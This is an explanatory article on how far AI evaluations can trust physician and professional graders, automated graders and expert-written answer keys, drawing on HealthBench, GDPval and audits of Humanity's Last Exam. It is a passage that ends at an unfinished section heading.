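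They began with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of grades around their average among its possible sources. If one physician passes 85 per cent of replies and colleagues pass 77 per cent, part of the spread comes from that physician. If most replies fail a particular criterion no matter who grades them, part comes from the criterion. The remainder is the spread that neither the physician nor the criterion can predict.

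The researchers counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and treated each grade as the overall average plus one adjustment for the physician, another for the criterion, and a remainder. The last column below is the square root of each variance, which gives the typical size of an adjustment.

| Source | Variance | Share of total | Typical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 7 percentage points |
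| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 17 percentage points |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% | – |

Some physicians grade more strictly than others, but this accounts for very little of the variation in grades. The unexplained 81.8 per cent includes differences in the quality of the replies, so it does not measure disagreement alone. Even if every physician agreed about every case, good replies would still pass and bad ones would still fail, and much of that variation would be counted in the unexplained share.

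The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much differences in leniency contribute to disagreement between physicians. When grades are 0 or 1, the variance between two physicians grading the same case is half the rate at which they disagree. They disagree about 22 per cent of the time, so the variance is 0.11, roughly three-fifths of the total. Differences in leniency account for 0.0043 of that 0.11, or about 4 per cent. If every physician were equally strict, the disagreement rate would fall from about 22 to about 21 per cent.

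A direct test supports the same conclusion. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also estimated that the criterion being applied accounts for between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent of disagreement, depending on the method. Although some criteria are much harder to meet than others, physicians don't disagree much more about them.

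Other factors explained little more of the disagreement. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criterion and the length of the reply together explained only 1.2 per cent of the variation. The researchers also couldn't reliably predict which cases would split the physicians. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a model using features such as length and wording picked the disputed one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer therefore can't easily save money by paying a second physician to grade only the cases likely to be disputed.

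### Middling answers and missing information

Physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality. They split on 1.9 per cent of the replies that nearly everyone passed, compared with 38.5 per cent of those with a pass rate below one half.

This pattern arises partly from how the researchers measured quality. They used the share of physicians who passed a reply, so a share near one half means the physicians split. When they excluded the grade in question from the quality measure, the relationship remained but explained only 3 per cent of the variation. The figures are also less convincing for bad replies, because the lowest group combines middling and terrible ones.

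In a separate exercise, physicians labelled conversations by whether they contained uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Some conversations left out information or used ambiguous wording, which a better question could fix. In others, the only uncertainty was medical, so rewording the question would not resolve it.

| Conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
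| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the probability that physicians split divided by the probability that they don't. They are 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39, for the last row, compared with 0.15 for conversations without uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval around the odds ratio of 2.55 runs from 2.13 to 3.06, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

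Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement, which seems odd. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good reply should admit it. Criteria about hedging did have the lowest disagreement of any group, at 19.2 per cent. A modest effect is still possible, since the interval around the estimate of 1.01 runs from 0.82 to 1.25.

Even the strong result for missing information explains only about 3.4 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Physicians agreed on 72 per cent of the cases where something was missing or ambiguous, and split on 13 per cent of the cases where nothing was missing or ambiguous. Knowing which category a case belongs to is therefore little help in predicting whether physicians will disagree on it.

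The fix could still help. If disagreement on the 3,420 affected cases fell to the 13.2 per cent seen elsewhere, the overall rate in this group would drop from about 19 to 13 per cent. This estimate is optimistic. Nobody tested it by rewriting the conversations and having physicians grade them again, and vague conversations may differ in other ways too, such as which criteria apply to them.

HealthBench also deliberately omits information from some conversations to see whether the chatbot asks for it. Filling those gaps would ruin the test. A developer could instead tell the graders how to grade replies in these conversations, for example whether to pass one that asks a good question but gives no advice.

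### What this means for hiring physicians

If private grading works the same way, replacing one group of qualified physicians with another would change little, and giving the graders fuller information would help somewhat. HealthBench had no lay graders, so it can't show that cheaper lay graders would do as well as physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas also leave open whether specialists should grade questions in their own field. They found no benefit, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they acknowledge that such a weak guess could have hidden a real effect. Until someone repeats the test with known specialties, sending eye questions to eye doctors seems sensible.

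Nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, because none of them graded the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies, pathologists who reread slides with borderline abnormal cells agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 per cent of the time. More grades per case would help if physicians are similarly inconsistent about chatbot replies, but would settle little if they consistently hold different views.

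### Calibration rounds and adjudication

In a *calibration round*, labellers grade the same small batch and discuss their differences before the real work starts. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of AI advice, two raters separately scored the same 10 replies on scales from 0 to 3. They discussed any gap of 2 points or more, agreed on how to read recurring ambiguities, and checked whether either was consistently too harsh.

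*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work, recommends a fuller version for experts. The calibration batch contains many edge cases, because easy cases would produce agreement without revealing how each expert interprets the rules. The experts then reconcile their specific disagreements, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock. Chen and colleagues describe the workflow as effective in practice, based on their experience using it rather than a measurement of how much it improves the labels.

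*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports agreement before and after two labellers revised their guideline, though not in medicine. They judged 120 recorded runs of AI agents on three questions. On one question they agreed on only 78 runs (65 per cent), so they held a single meeting, revised the guideline and judged the runs again. Agreement rose to 89 runs (74.2 per cent), although some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same runs twice. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31, partly because both labellers answered "yes" most of the time.

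Calibration meetings may help less with physicians. They work best when graders are too strict or rules are unclear, but in HealthBench, neither which physician was grading nor which criterion they applied explained much of the disagreement. Most of it depended on how a particular reply fitted a particular criterion, which a discussion of general rules may not settle.

Adjudication resolves the disputed case itself, and it requires fewer grades than getting three opinions on every case. If two physicians grade each case and a third grades only those on which they disagree, HealthBench's 22.5 per cent disagreement rate implies about 2.2 grades per case instead of 3. A third physician who only breaks ties produces the same result as a majority vote of three. One who also reads the others' reasons might do better. But if the first two physicians make the same mistake, the third never sees the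 case.

Adjudicated labels can also make automated graders look better than they are. In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 grades, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. Physician co-authors and colleagues then resolved the disagreements. All nine automated graders tested against the resulting labels scored between 0.795 and 0.851, higher than the physicians had scored against each other.

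The comparison favours the models because it measures them against settled labels, but measures each physician against another physician, who can also be wrong. Two physicians who are each right 86 per cent of the time, and make independent mistakes, agree only about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Each physician might therefore match the settled labels about as well as the best model did.

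*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer design. Three senior physicians grade every criterion, and the researchers compare each physician's grade with the grade the other two agree on. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides.

### When the rubric is wrong

Physicians can agree that a reply meets a criterion even when the criterion doesn't belong in the rubric. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original rubrics, not from translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric awarded 7 points for advising a patient to stop a medication and also deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because several physicians had contributed criteria without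 reconciling them.

The 79 conversations weren't a random sample of HealthBench, so they can't give an error rate for the whole test. But they show why checking that graders agree isn't enough. Two physicians can both correctly mark the first-aid criterion as met, and the good reply still loses 8 points. In reinforcement learning, a rubric like that would train a model to stop giving the advice.

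Hisada and colleagues caught such errors by having physicians review the criteria. A model drafted the Japanese version, a specialist revised it, and two other physicians checked every criterion while grading a reply. The two reviewers approved 93.6 per cent of the criteria without changes. The team allotted an hour of physician time per conversation, which is practical for 79 conversations, but all of HealthBench would take 5,000 hours at that rate.

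Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that even careful review leaves a deeper problem, because it still treats medical opinion as the truth. They want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. Outcomes could show that a model was right when the physicians were wrong, which a rubric based on physicians' opinions can't do. But outcomes need careful interpretation, and many things HealthBench grades, such as the clarity of a reply, have no obvious outcome to measure.

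### When physicians edit a model's answers

OpenAI also tested whether physicians could improve replies that models had already written. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench. Those who started from the replies of September 2024 models scored 0.31, which OpenAI reported was an improvement on the original replies. Physicians who started from the replies of April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49.

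The physicians' score of 0.13 is a poor measure of their medical skill. According to Inspect Evals, 39 per cent of HealthBench's criteria reward completeness. A short reply loses many of those points even if everything in it is correct. Physicians probably wrote shorter replies than the models did.

The result for the newer models matters more to anyone buying labels, because a developer who had paid physicians to edit those replies would have got training examples that scored no better than the unedited ones. The edits may still have made the replies safer, since a physician can remove a dangerous mistake that no grading criterion mentions. GPT-4.1 was also both the grader and one of the April 2025 models, so any bias toward its own style could have hidden an improvement.

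### Harder cases and more review

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of how well chatbots handle the work clinicians bring to them, such as choosing a treatment or writing up notes. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, with contributions from 190 physicians in 50 countries. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test, describes three stages of checking. One physician created the conversation, wrote the rubric and rated the model's reply from 1 to 7. A second reviewed the realism, difficulty and rubric. A final adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the content was clinically accurate.

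This process would probably have caught a rubric that both rewards and punishes the same advice. However, the selection of tasks makes faulty rubrics harder to keep out. OpenAI included difficult cases at about 3.5 times their original rate, and about a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. Some of those failures may really be faults in the physician's rubric, which the later reviewers have to catch.

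OpenAI also gave physicians better conditions for writing their own replies. Each worked on tasks relevant to their specialty, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. Their replies scored 0.437, compared with 0.481 for GPT-5.4 alone and 0.590 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. The physicians' score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.13, because the tasks were different and the new test deducts points for long replies.

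Even after this review, a model applies the rubric, and the choice of model affects the score. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's medical system on all 525 tasks. It scored 0.627 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 0.659 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The system runs on Gemini models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

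## Professionals comparing finished work

HealthBench's physicians graded replies one criterion at a time. Professionals can also judge work as a whole by choosing the better of two finished documents. Developers train reward models on such comparisons and keep most of them private, but OpenAI has published a test, GDPval, that relies on comparisons of the same kind. GDPval shows how often experienced professionals make the same choice about the same work. Because its comparisons were made for a test rather than for training, its figures can only suggest how reliable the private ones are.

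### From a request to a verdict

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years of experience. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and paid contributors at least $40 an hour.

The conference poster for *GDPval* reproduces one task from a private golf club in Hawaii. New members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home, and a concierge has to write a manual for booking these stays. The task's author wrote the request, attached one file with the booking steps and another with screenshots, and supplied a finished PDF manual.

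Every task then went through at least three stages of review. A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it resembled real work and that a colleague could do it from the files provided. Another expert then sent it back for changes until it was good enough. Tasks received five human reviews on average. OpenAI's models also screened them for problems such as missing files, but the experts made the final decisions.

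A model then received the same request and files. Other professionals from the occupation compared its work with the author's, without being told which was which. They rated the model's work better, worse or as good, and explained their choice in writing. The poster shows GPT-5's manual next to the human one, but not the experts' verdict. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first round. Across the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts rated its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

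The experts could sometimes guess who had written what. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have let those clues influence their comparisons.

Seven models attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 13,860 comparisons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so one person working full time would have needed over six years to make them all. OpenAI therefore also trained an automated grader.

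### How OpenAI counts agreement

The automated grader runs on GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, both pieces of work and a rubric written by experts, and picks the better piece. It agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time.

To calculate agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a score of 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the human expert's score and A is the automated grader's, their agreement on one piece of work is the average of

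1 − |H − A|.

Matching verdicts therefore count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and pairs where one verdict is a tie and the other a preference as 0.5. To measure agreement between experts, a second expert's score replaces A.

Two experts with 71 per cent agreement may therefore give the same verdict less than 71 per cent of the time. They might match on 71 comparisons out of 100 and reach opposite verdicts on 29. Or they might match on 60, reach opposite verdicts on 18, and differ on the other 22 because one expert calls a tie while the other picks a winner.

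Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The experts score about 21 points above that and the automated grader about 16, so the grader's advantage over chance is roughly a quarter smaller than the experts'. OpenAI describes the grader more favourably, as coming within 5 per cent of human agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use Cohen's kappa, because they considered it less suitable for ordered scores, but a weighted kappa, like the one in the empathy study, can handle them.

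Agreement also depends on which models the experts are grading. It was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's and seldom wins. The paper's 2026 conference version repeats the 2025 agreement figures, although the poster reports that the best newer model won or tied about 74 per cent of the time. The 71 per cent agreement rate may not hold for models that strong.

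Unclear tasks probably explain little of the disagreement. Experts called only about 8 per cent of the public tasks underspecified. Even if agreement on those tasks was only 50 per cent, agreement on the rest would still be only about 73 per cent.

### When the grader is related to the model

The automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. When it judged models from other developers, it agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier research showing that models often favour their own responses. Possible reasons include familiar style and shared mistakes. For example, a grader that runs on GPT-5 could misread the same table that GPT-5 misread while doing the task.

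Lower agreement doesn't prove favouritism, though. Experts also agreed less about stronger models, and the formula doesn't show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. The average of A − H would show this. A higher average for OpenAI's models than for equally good rivals would be much better evidence of favouritism.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows why the direction of disagreement matters. Its automated grader scored within 10 percentage points of a human in 40 per cent of cases, only slightly less often than two humans scored that close to each other (46.7 per cent). But the automated grader was also 6.4 points more lenient on average, a systematic error that these agreement rates don't measure.

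Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval with AI judges. According to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, the first version used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the company said it had tested for bias towards Gemini's own work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a panel of judges. Because the rankings come only from AI judges, they are not an independent check on OpenAI's figures for agreement with professionals.

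For AA-Briefcase, a similar test of office work, the company uses three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards related models, but only one decides each verdict. If every judge favoured models from its own developer by 9 points, those three developers' models would still gain 3 points on average, and a DeepSeek model would gain nothing. If all three judges voted on each verdict, the other two could overrule the biased one, but grading would cost about three times as much.

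OpenAI's grader also had no internet access, could run only one programming language and struggled with sounds other than speech. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the agreement figures for reasons like these, so the 66 per cent figure covers only tasks that the grader could handle. It might still save experts some time, but OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls it less reliable than the experts and rules out using it to replace them.

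### From agreement to accuracy

Under simple assumptions, experts would be right more than 71 per cent of the time and the grader more than 66 per cent. The assumptions are that every comparison has two options and one right answer, all experts are equally good, and everyone's errors are independent.

Let p be the chance that an expert is right. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

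p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71.

This rearranges to (2p − 1)² = 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42. The square root of 0.42 is about 0.648, so p is (1 + 0.648) / 2, or about 82 per cent.

The grader, with accuracy q, agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.66.

This rearranges to (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 0.648 gives 2q − 1 = 0.494, so q is about 75 per cent. (The unrounded agreement figures give 74.)

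The first equation has another solution, in which experts are right only 18 per cent of the time, because two people who usually make the same wrong choice also agree often. The agreement figure can't rule this out, though it would be strange if professionals did that badly in their own field.

Allowing for ties changes the estimate very little. If each expert independently calls a tie on 10 per cent of comparisons, agreement of 71 per cent would fit experts who choose the better work 77 per cent of the time and the worse work 13 per cent. Counting each tie as half right, their accuracy is again 82 per cent.

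The assumption that each comparison has one right answer is harder to defend, because the experts considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Suppose one document is plainly better in 42 of 100 comparisons and every expert chooses it, while the other 58 comparisons are matters of taste that divide experts evenly. Two experts would then agree on all 42 and on half of the 58, or 71 in total, without either making a mistake.

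A follow-up exercise suggests that many of the choices were close. OpenAI took cases where an expert had preferred the human's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how serious the model's failure was. In 23 per cent of the ratings, they said the model's work was better. The most common rating was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. The second group probably knew the model had lost, since one option was to disagree with the first expert. Knowing this may have discouraged some from disagreeing.

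Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis cited the 71 per cent as a grading problem when it launched a rival test. Disagreement is a problem if the experts are making mistakes, but if they have different, reasonable tastes, forcing them to agree would make the test less realistic.

The least safe assumption is that experts make errors independently. The Decoder (2025) notes that neat formatting and strong visuals can win comparisons even when the content is no better. Suppose that in one comparison out of ten, an attractive layout hides a serious mistake and every expert chooses the wrong document, while errors on the other nine are independent. The grader's accuracy then depends on whether the layout misleads it too.

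| Assumption | Each expert is right | Grader is right |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 82% | 75% |
| Layout fools the experts and the grader | 72% | 63% |
| Layout fools the experts but not the grader | 72% | 90% |

All three rows produce the same agreement rates, 71 per cent between experts and 66 per cent between the grader and an expert. The published figures therefore fit both a grader that is worse than the experts and one that is much better.

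### What could show that a grader is better

If an expert is right on 82 per cent of comparisons, a perfect grader would agree with that expert only 82 per cent of the time. Each of the expert's mistakes would count against the grader.

A grader can also agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other without being more accurate. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a test of financial and legal advice, an automated grader agreed with experts 80.2 per cent of the time and two experts agreed 79.6 per cent of the time. Scale AI, a data company, reasonably calls this "on par". Even a larger lead might mean little. If experts split 70 to 30 on a matter of taste, with no right answer, two experts agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a grader that always gives the majority view agrees with an expert 70 per cent of the time.

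Narrower questions reduce the role of taste. *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, applied OpenAI's formula to pass-or-fail criteria. Humans agreed with each other 99.8 per cent of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 96.2 per cent of the time. The paper reports this as 96.4 per cent of human agreement, but the grader disagreed with a human on 3.8 per cent of verdicts, 19 times the rate at which humans disagreed with each other. In some of its errors, the grader failed work whose wording experts had accepted as equivalent. Near-perfect agreement also can't show that the criteria are the right ones, as HealthBench's faulty first-aid criterion demonstrated.

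Adjudicated verdicts are a better standard than one expert's opinion if the adjudicators don't see the automated grade first. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, two people graded answers separately and then discussed the 22 requests on which they differed, without seeing the model's grades. Across all the answers they checked, the automated grader agreed with the settled grades 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 and 87.9 per cent for each person's first grades. This isn't a fair comparison of the grader with the humans, because the settled grades came from the same two people.

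For GDPval, a fairer test would have a separate panel of experts check both documents against the source files and agree on a verdict without seeing any earlier grades. OpenAI could then compare the automated grader's verdicts and a new expert's verdicts with the panel's. If the grader matched the panel more often than the expert did over many tasks, that would be good evidence that the grader was more accurate, unless it shared a bias toward attractive layouts with the panel.

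Measuring real outcomes could expose even that weakness. The golf club could give the two manuals to different groups of new concierges and count the booking mistakes each group makes. This would show how useful the manuals are, but it would take far longer than asking an expert to choose between two PDFs. A similar test would be harder for a legal brief, because a court's decision depends on much more than the quality of the writing.

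## Wrong answer keys in two expert-written exams

An exam question is supposed to have one right answer, so a second expert can show when the answer key is wrong. Researchers have rechecked two of the hardest tests of AI models in this way. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across academic subjects, and FrontierMath has a few hundred problems in advanced mathematics. Specialists wrote both tests, and both contained a surprising number of errors.

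Neither exam is training data, but Humanity's Last Exam was designed to consist of questions that the best models got wrong, and developers now commission many training tasks with the same aim.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the exam with Scale AI. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, and offered up to $5,000 per question from a prize pool of $500,000 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). With each question, contributors submitted an answer key and a *rationale*, a written explanation of why the answer is right.

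The submission site then gave the question to several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees read those questions in two rounds. In the first they scored each question and suggested improvements, and in the second they and the organisers chose which questions to keep. The reviewers checked whether each question was precise, difficult and within the guidelines. They did not have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

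A reviewer can notice vague wording in five minutes, but can rarely check a long derivation or find the paper that settles a point in biochemistry. For many of the hardest questions, the main evidence that the key was correct was therefore that its writer said so. The only other evidence about the key was that several models had given a different answer, which counted in the question's favour under the rules.

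### The chemistry and biology audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The audit covered the 321 questions that had no images, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts to compare each official answer with published research.

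About 30 per cent of the answers directly contradicted peer-reviewed work. Research supported about half, and whether the remaining 20 per cent were correct depended on how one read the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure, 29 per cent or about 93 questions, and attributes the errors partly to how little time reviewers spent on each question. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

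An answer key can be right even when published papers contradict it. The papers may be wrong or out of date, and an agent searching for conflicting evidence may find a paper about a slightly different organism or reaction. The audit could also miss errors, because published papers would support a widely repeated mistake.

Phan and colleagues responded by revising their paper and adding their own checks. They estimate that experts dispute 15.4 per cent of answers in the public exam as a whole. The figure was about 18 per cent for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that several reviewers examined. It would have been 25 per cent, close to FutureHouse's result, if one reviewer's dissent had been enough to count a question as disputed.

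They defend the stricter count by saying that one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that confirmed the original answer. This argument is reasonable. If three reviewers each wrongly dispute 4 per cent of correct keys, independently of one another, 11.5 per cent of correct keys will be disputed by at least one reviewer (1 − 0.96³). An audit that counts every objection would therefore report many errors that don't exist.

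But a lone dissenter can be the only person who knows the relevant paper, and then a majority vote keeps the wrong key. No one can say whether 18 or 25 per cent is closer to the truth without knowing the correct answers to the split questions. The two audits also covered different questions, since FutureHouse's set did not include health as a separate subject.

Phan and colleagues call their figures rates of expert disagreement, not error rates, and compare them with disagreement on other difficult tests. The comparison with medicine offers limited reassurance because HealthBench's criteria left physicians some room for opinion, while this exam requires questions with one unambiguous answer. A question fails that requirement if experts reasonably disagree about its answer, even if the key is defensible. At a disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent, about 385 of the 2,500 questions would fail.

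### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the entire exam. They judged each item's question, final answer and rationale separately.

Outside subject experts first marked each part as valid or not. Several models then attempted every question eight times, and their final answers were compared with the key. When all the strong models failed, the experts might look again for a missing condition or a wrong key, but agreement among the models did not count as proof that the key was right. Internal reviewers considered the evidence from the experts and the models, and passed an item only if they had positive reason to think its question and answer were correct. An item could therefore fail this stage even if nobody had found a mistake in it.

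Two outside teams of experts then worked separately on the items that seemed repairable. Each team corrected the question first, then the solution, then the answer. Models generated more possible repairs, and the internal experts chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where a second expert can usually reproduce an answer.

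| Outcome | Questions | Share of exam |
|---|---|---|
| Passed unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Many of the 1,143 revised items had a correct answer and a faulty rationale, so the table does not show that three-quarters of the exam was wrong. A faulty rationale does not affect a model's score because the marking uses only the final answer. Among the items that did not pass unchanged, about half the answers were valid, but more rationales were invalid than valid. Some revisions to questions only fixed faulty notation, which was by far the most common problem in computer science questions.

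In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts judged fewer than a third of the remaining answers valid, mostly because they couldn't tell whether an answer was right, rather than because they had found an error. For each uncertain item, they noted what kind of specialist might settle it.

The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect marking. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points from the revision on the text-only questions, and 38.04 points on the subset whose question or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26 per cent, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24 and 29 per cent. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore needed a change to the wording or the key, and some of the uncertain ones may need one too.

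### What the errors looked like

Some keys were wrong. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles, and the key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem. The auditors changed the answer to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A mathematics key gave a plausible formula that failed when the auditors worked out the first few cases by hand.

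In one chemistry item, the error was in the question itself. It gave inconsistent masses for a cluster of three proteins and the fatty molecules attached to them, so a model could do every step correctly and still have no way to reach a sound answer. With the corrected figures, each fatty molecule weighs 1,501 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), which fits a known lipid called cardiolipin.

One correction is open to dispute. In *speculative decoding*, a technique for making language models faster, a small draft model guesses the next words and a larger target model accepts or rejects each guess. The question asked what share of guesses the target should accept if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because a graphics chip may use different routines for the two calculations and round the results slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, because the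 target accepts a guess with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

and identical models give identical probabilities.

The auditors are right about the theory, but the question's author may well have been right about what an engineer would see on real hardware. Unless the wording makes clear which is meant, rewriting the question would be safer than replacing one expert's answer with another's.

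### Why the corrected questions look easy

The seven models in the results table of *HLE-Verified* gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the text-only exam, but the paper's summary gives the range as 7 to 10. The last column below is calculated from the other scores, assuming the changed questions make up 26 per cent of the exam, and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
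|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The models' order on the whole exam did not change, because the faulty questions had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. The original exam was therefore still a reasonable way to compare models, but its scores were a poor measure of how good each one was.

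Oddly, once the auditors had corrected the changed questions, every model did at least as well on them as on the rest of the exam, and the weaker models did much better. Grok 4.1 got 43 per cent of the corrected questions right but only about 24 per cent of the others. The gap between the best and worst models in the table was about 24 percentage points on the unchanged questions and 9 on the corrected ones.

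One explanation is that many of these questions were never very hard. The original screen rejected any question for which a model's answer matched the key, so it would have removed an easy question with a correct key but kept the same question with a wrong one.

The other explanation is that the audit biased the corrected keys toward the models' answers. The auditors used models to find suspicious keys and propose repairs, and the prompt for repairs included earlier model answers. An error was easier to notice when the models agreed on a better answer. If experts also accepted a few plausible but wrong proposals, the corrected keys would match the models' answers too often. Zhai and colleagues gave experts the final decision to prevent this, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it worked. Experts who had never seen a model's answer could solve a sample of the corrected questions,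 and comparing their answers with the new keys would show whether it did.

Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, so they may have an interest in the result. There is no sign that they favoured their own product, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, about the same as its rivals.

The models had to state their confidence with each answer, and low confidence is a weaker clue to faulty wording. When the auditors repaired flaws in the questions themselves, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. A wrong key should not lower confidence if the question is clear, so an auditor who looked only for low confidence would miss many bad keys.

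### How screening concentrates errors

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50, or 5 per cent, have wrong keys. The organisers keep only those that a model gets wrong according to the key. Say that the model misses 20 per cent of the questions with right keys, and 98 per cent of those with wrong keys, because it seldom makes exactly the same mistake as the author. The organisers then keep

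- 0.20 × 950 = 190 questions with right keys
- 0.98 × 50 = 49 questions with wrong keys

for a total of 239. Of these, 49 / 239, or 20.5 per cent, have wrong keys. Nobody became more careless between the first figure and the second. The screen removed four-fifths of the good questions and almost none of the bad ones.

In general, if e is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, r the rate at which the model misses questions with right keys, and w the rate at which it "misses" those with wrong keys, the share of wrong keys among the kept questions is

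e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r).

The effect grows as models improve. The next table keeps e at 5 per cent and w at 98 per cent.

| Share of right-key questions the model misses | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 98% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 20.5% |
| 5% | 50.8% |

A very weak model fails nearly every question, so its failures reveal little about the answer keys. When a model can answer 95 per cent of the good questions, about half of its apparent failures are mistakes by the question writers.

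For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (18.6 per cent) got past the models. If 3 per cent of all attempts had wrong keys and 98 per cent of those got past the models, about 16 per cent of the attempts that reached the reviewers would have had wrong keys (0.03 × 0.98 / 0.186). Phan and colleagues later estimated a similar share, 15.4 per cent, for the finished exam. The match may be a coincidence, because some attempts were rewordings of the same question and the reviewers presumably removed some errors. But the calculation shows that an exam could end up with this many wrong keys even if its contributors were careful.

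The screen may also have encouraged errors. A contributor whose question was too easy could reword it and try again. Some changes would make the problem harder, but others would leave out a condition needed to solve it, and the site accepted both if the models failed. With thousands of dollars available for a good question, few people would have looked for flaws in one that had just passed.

### Training tasks that a model must fail

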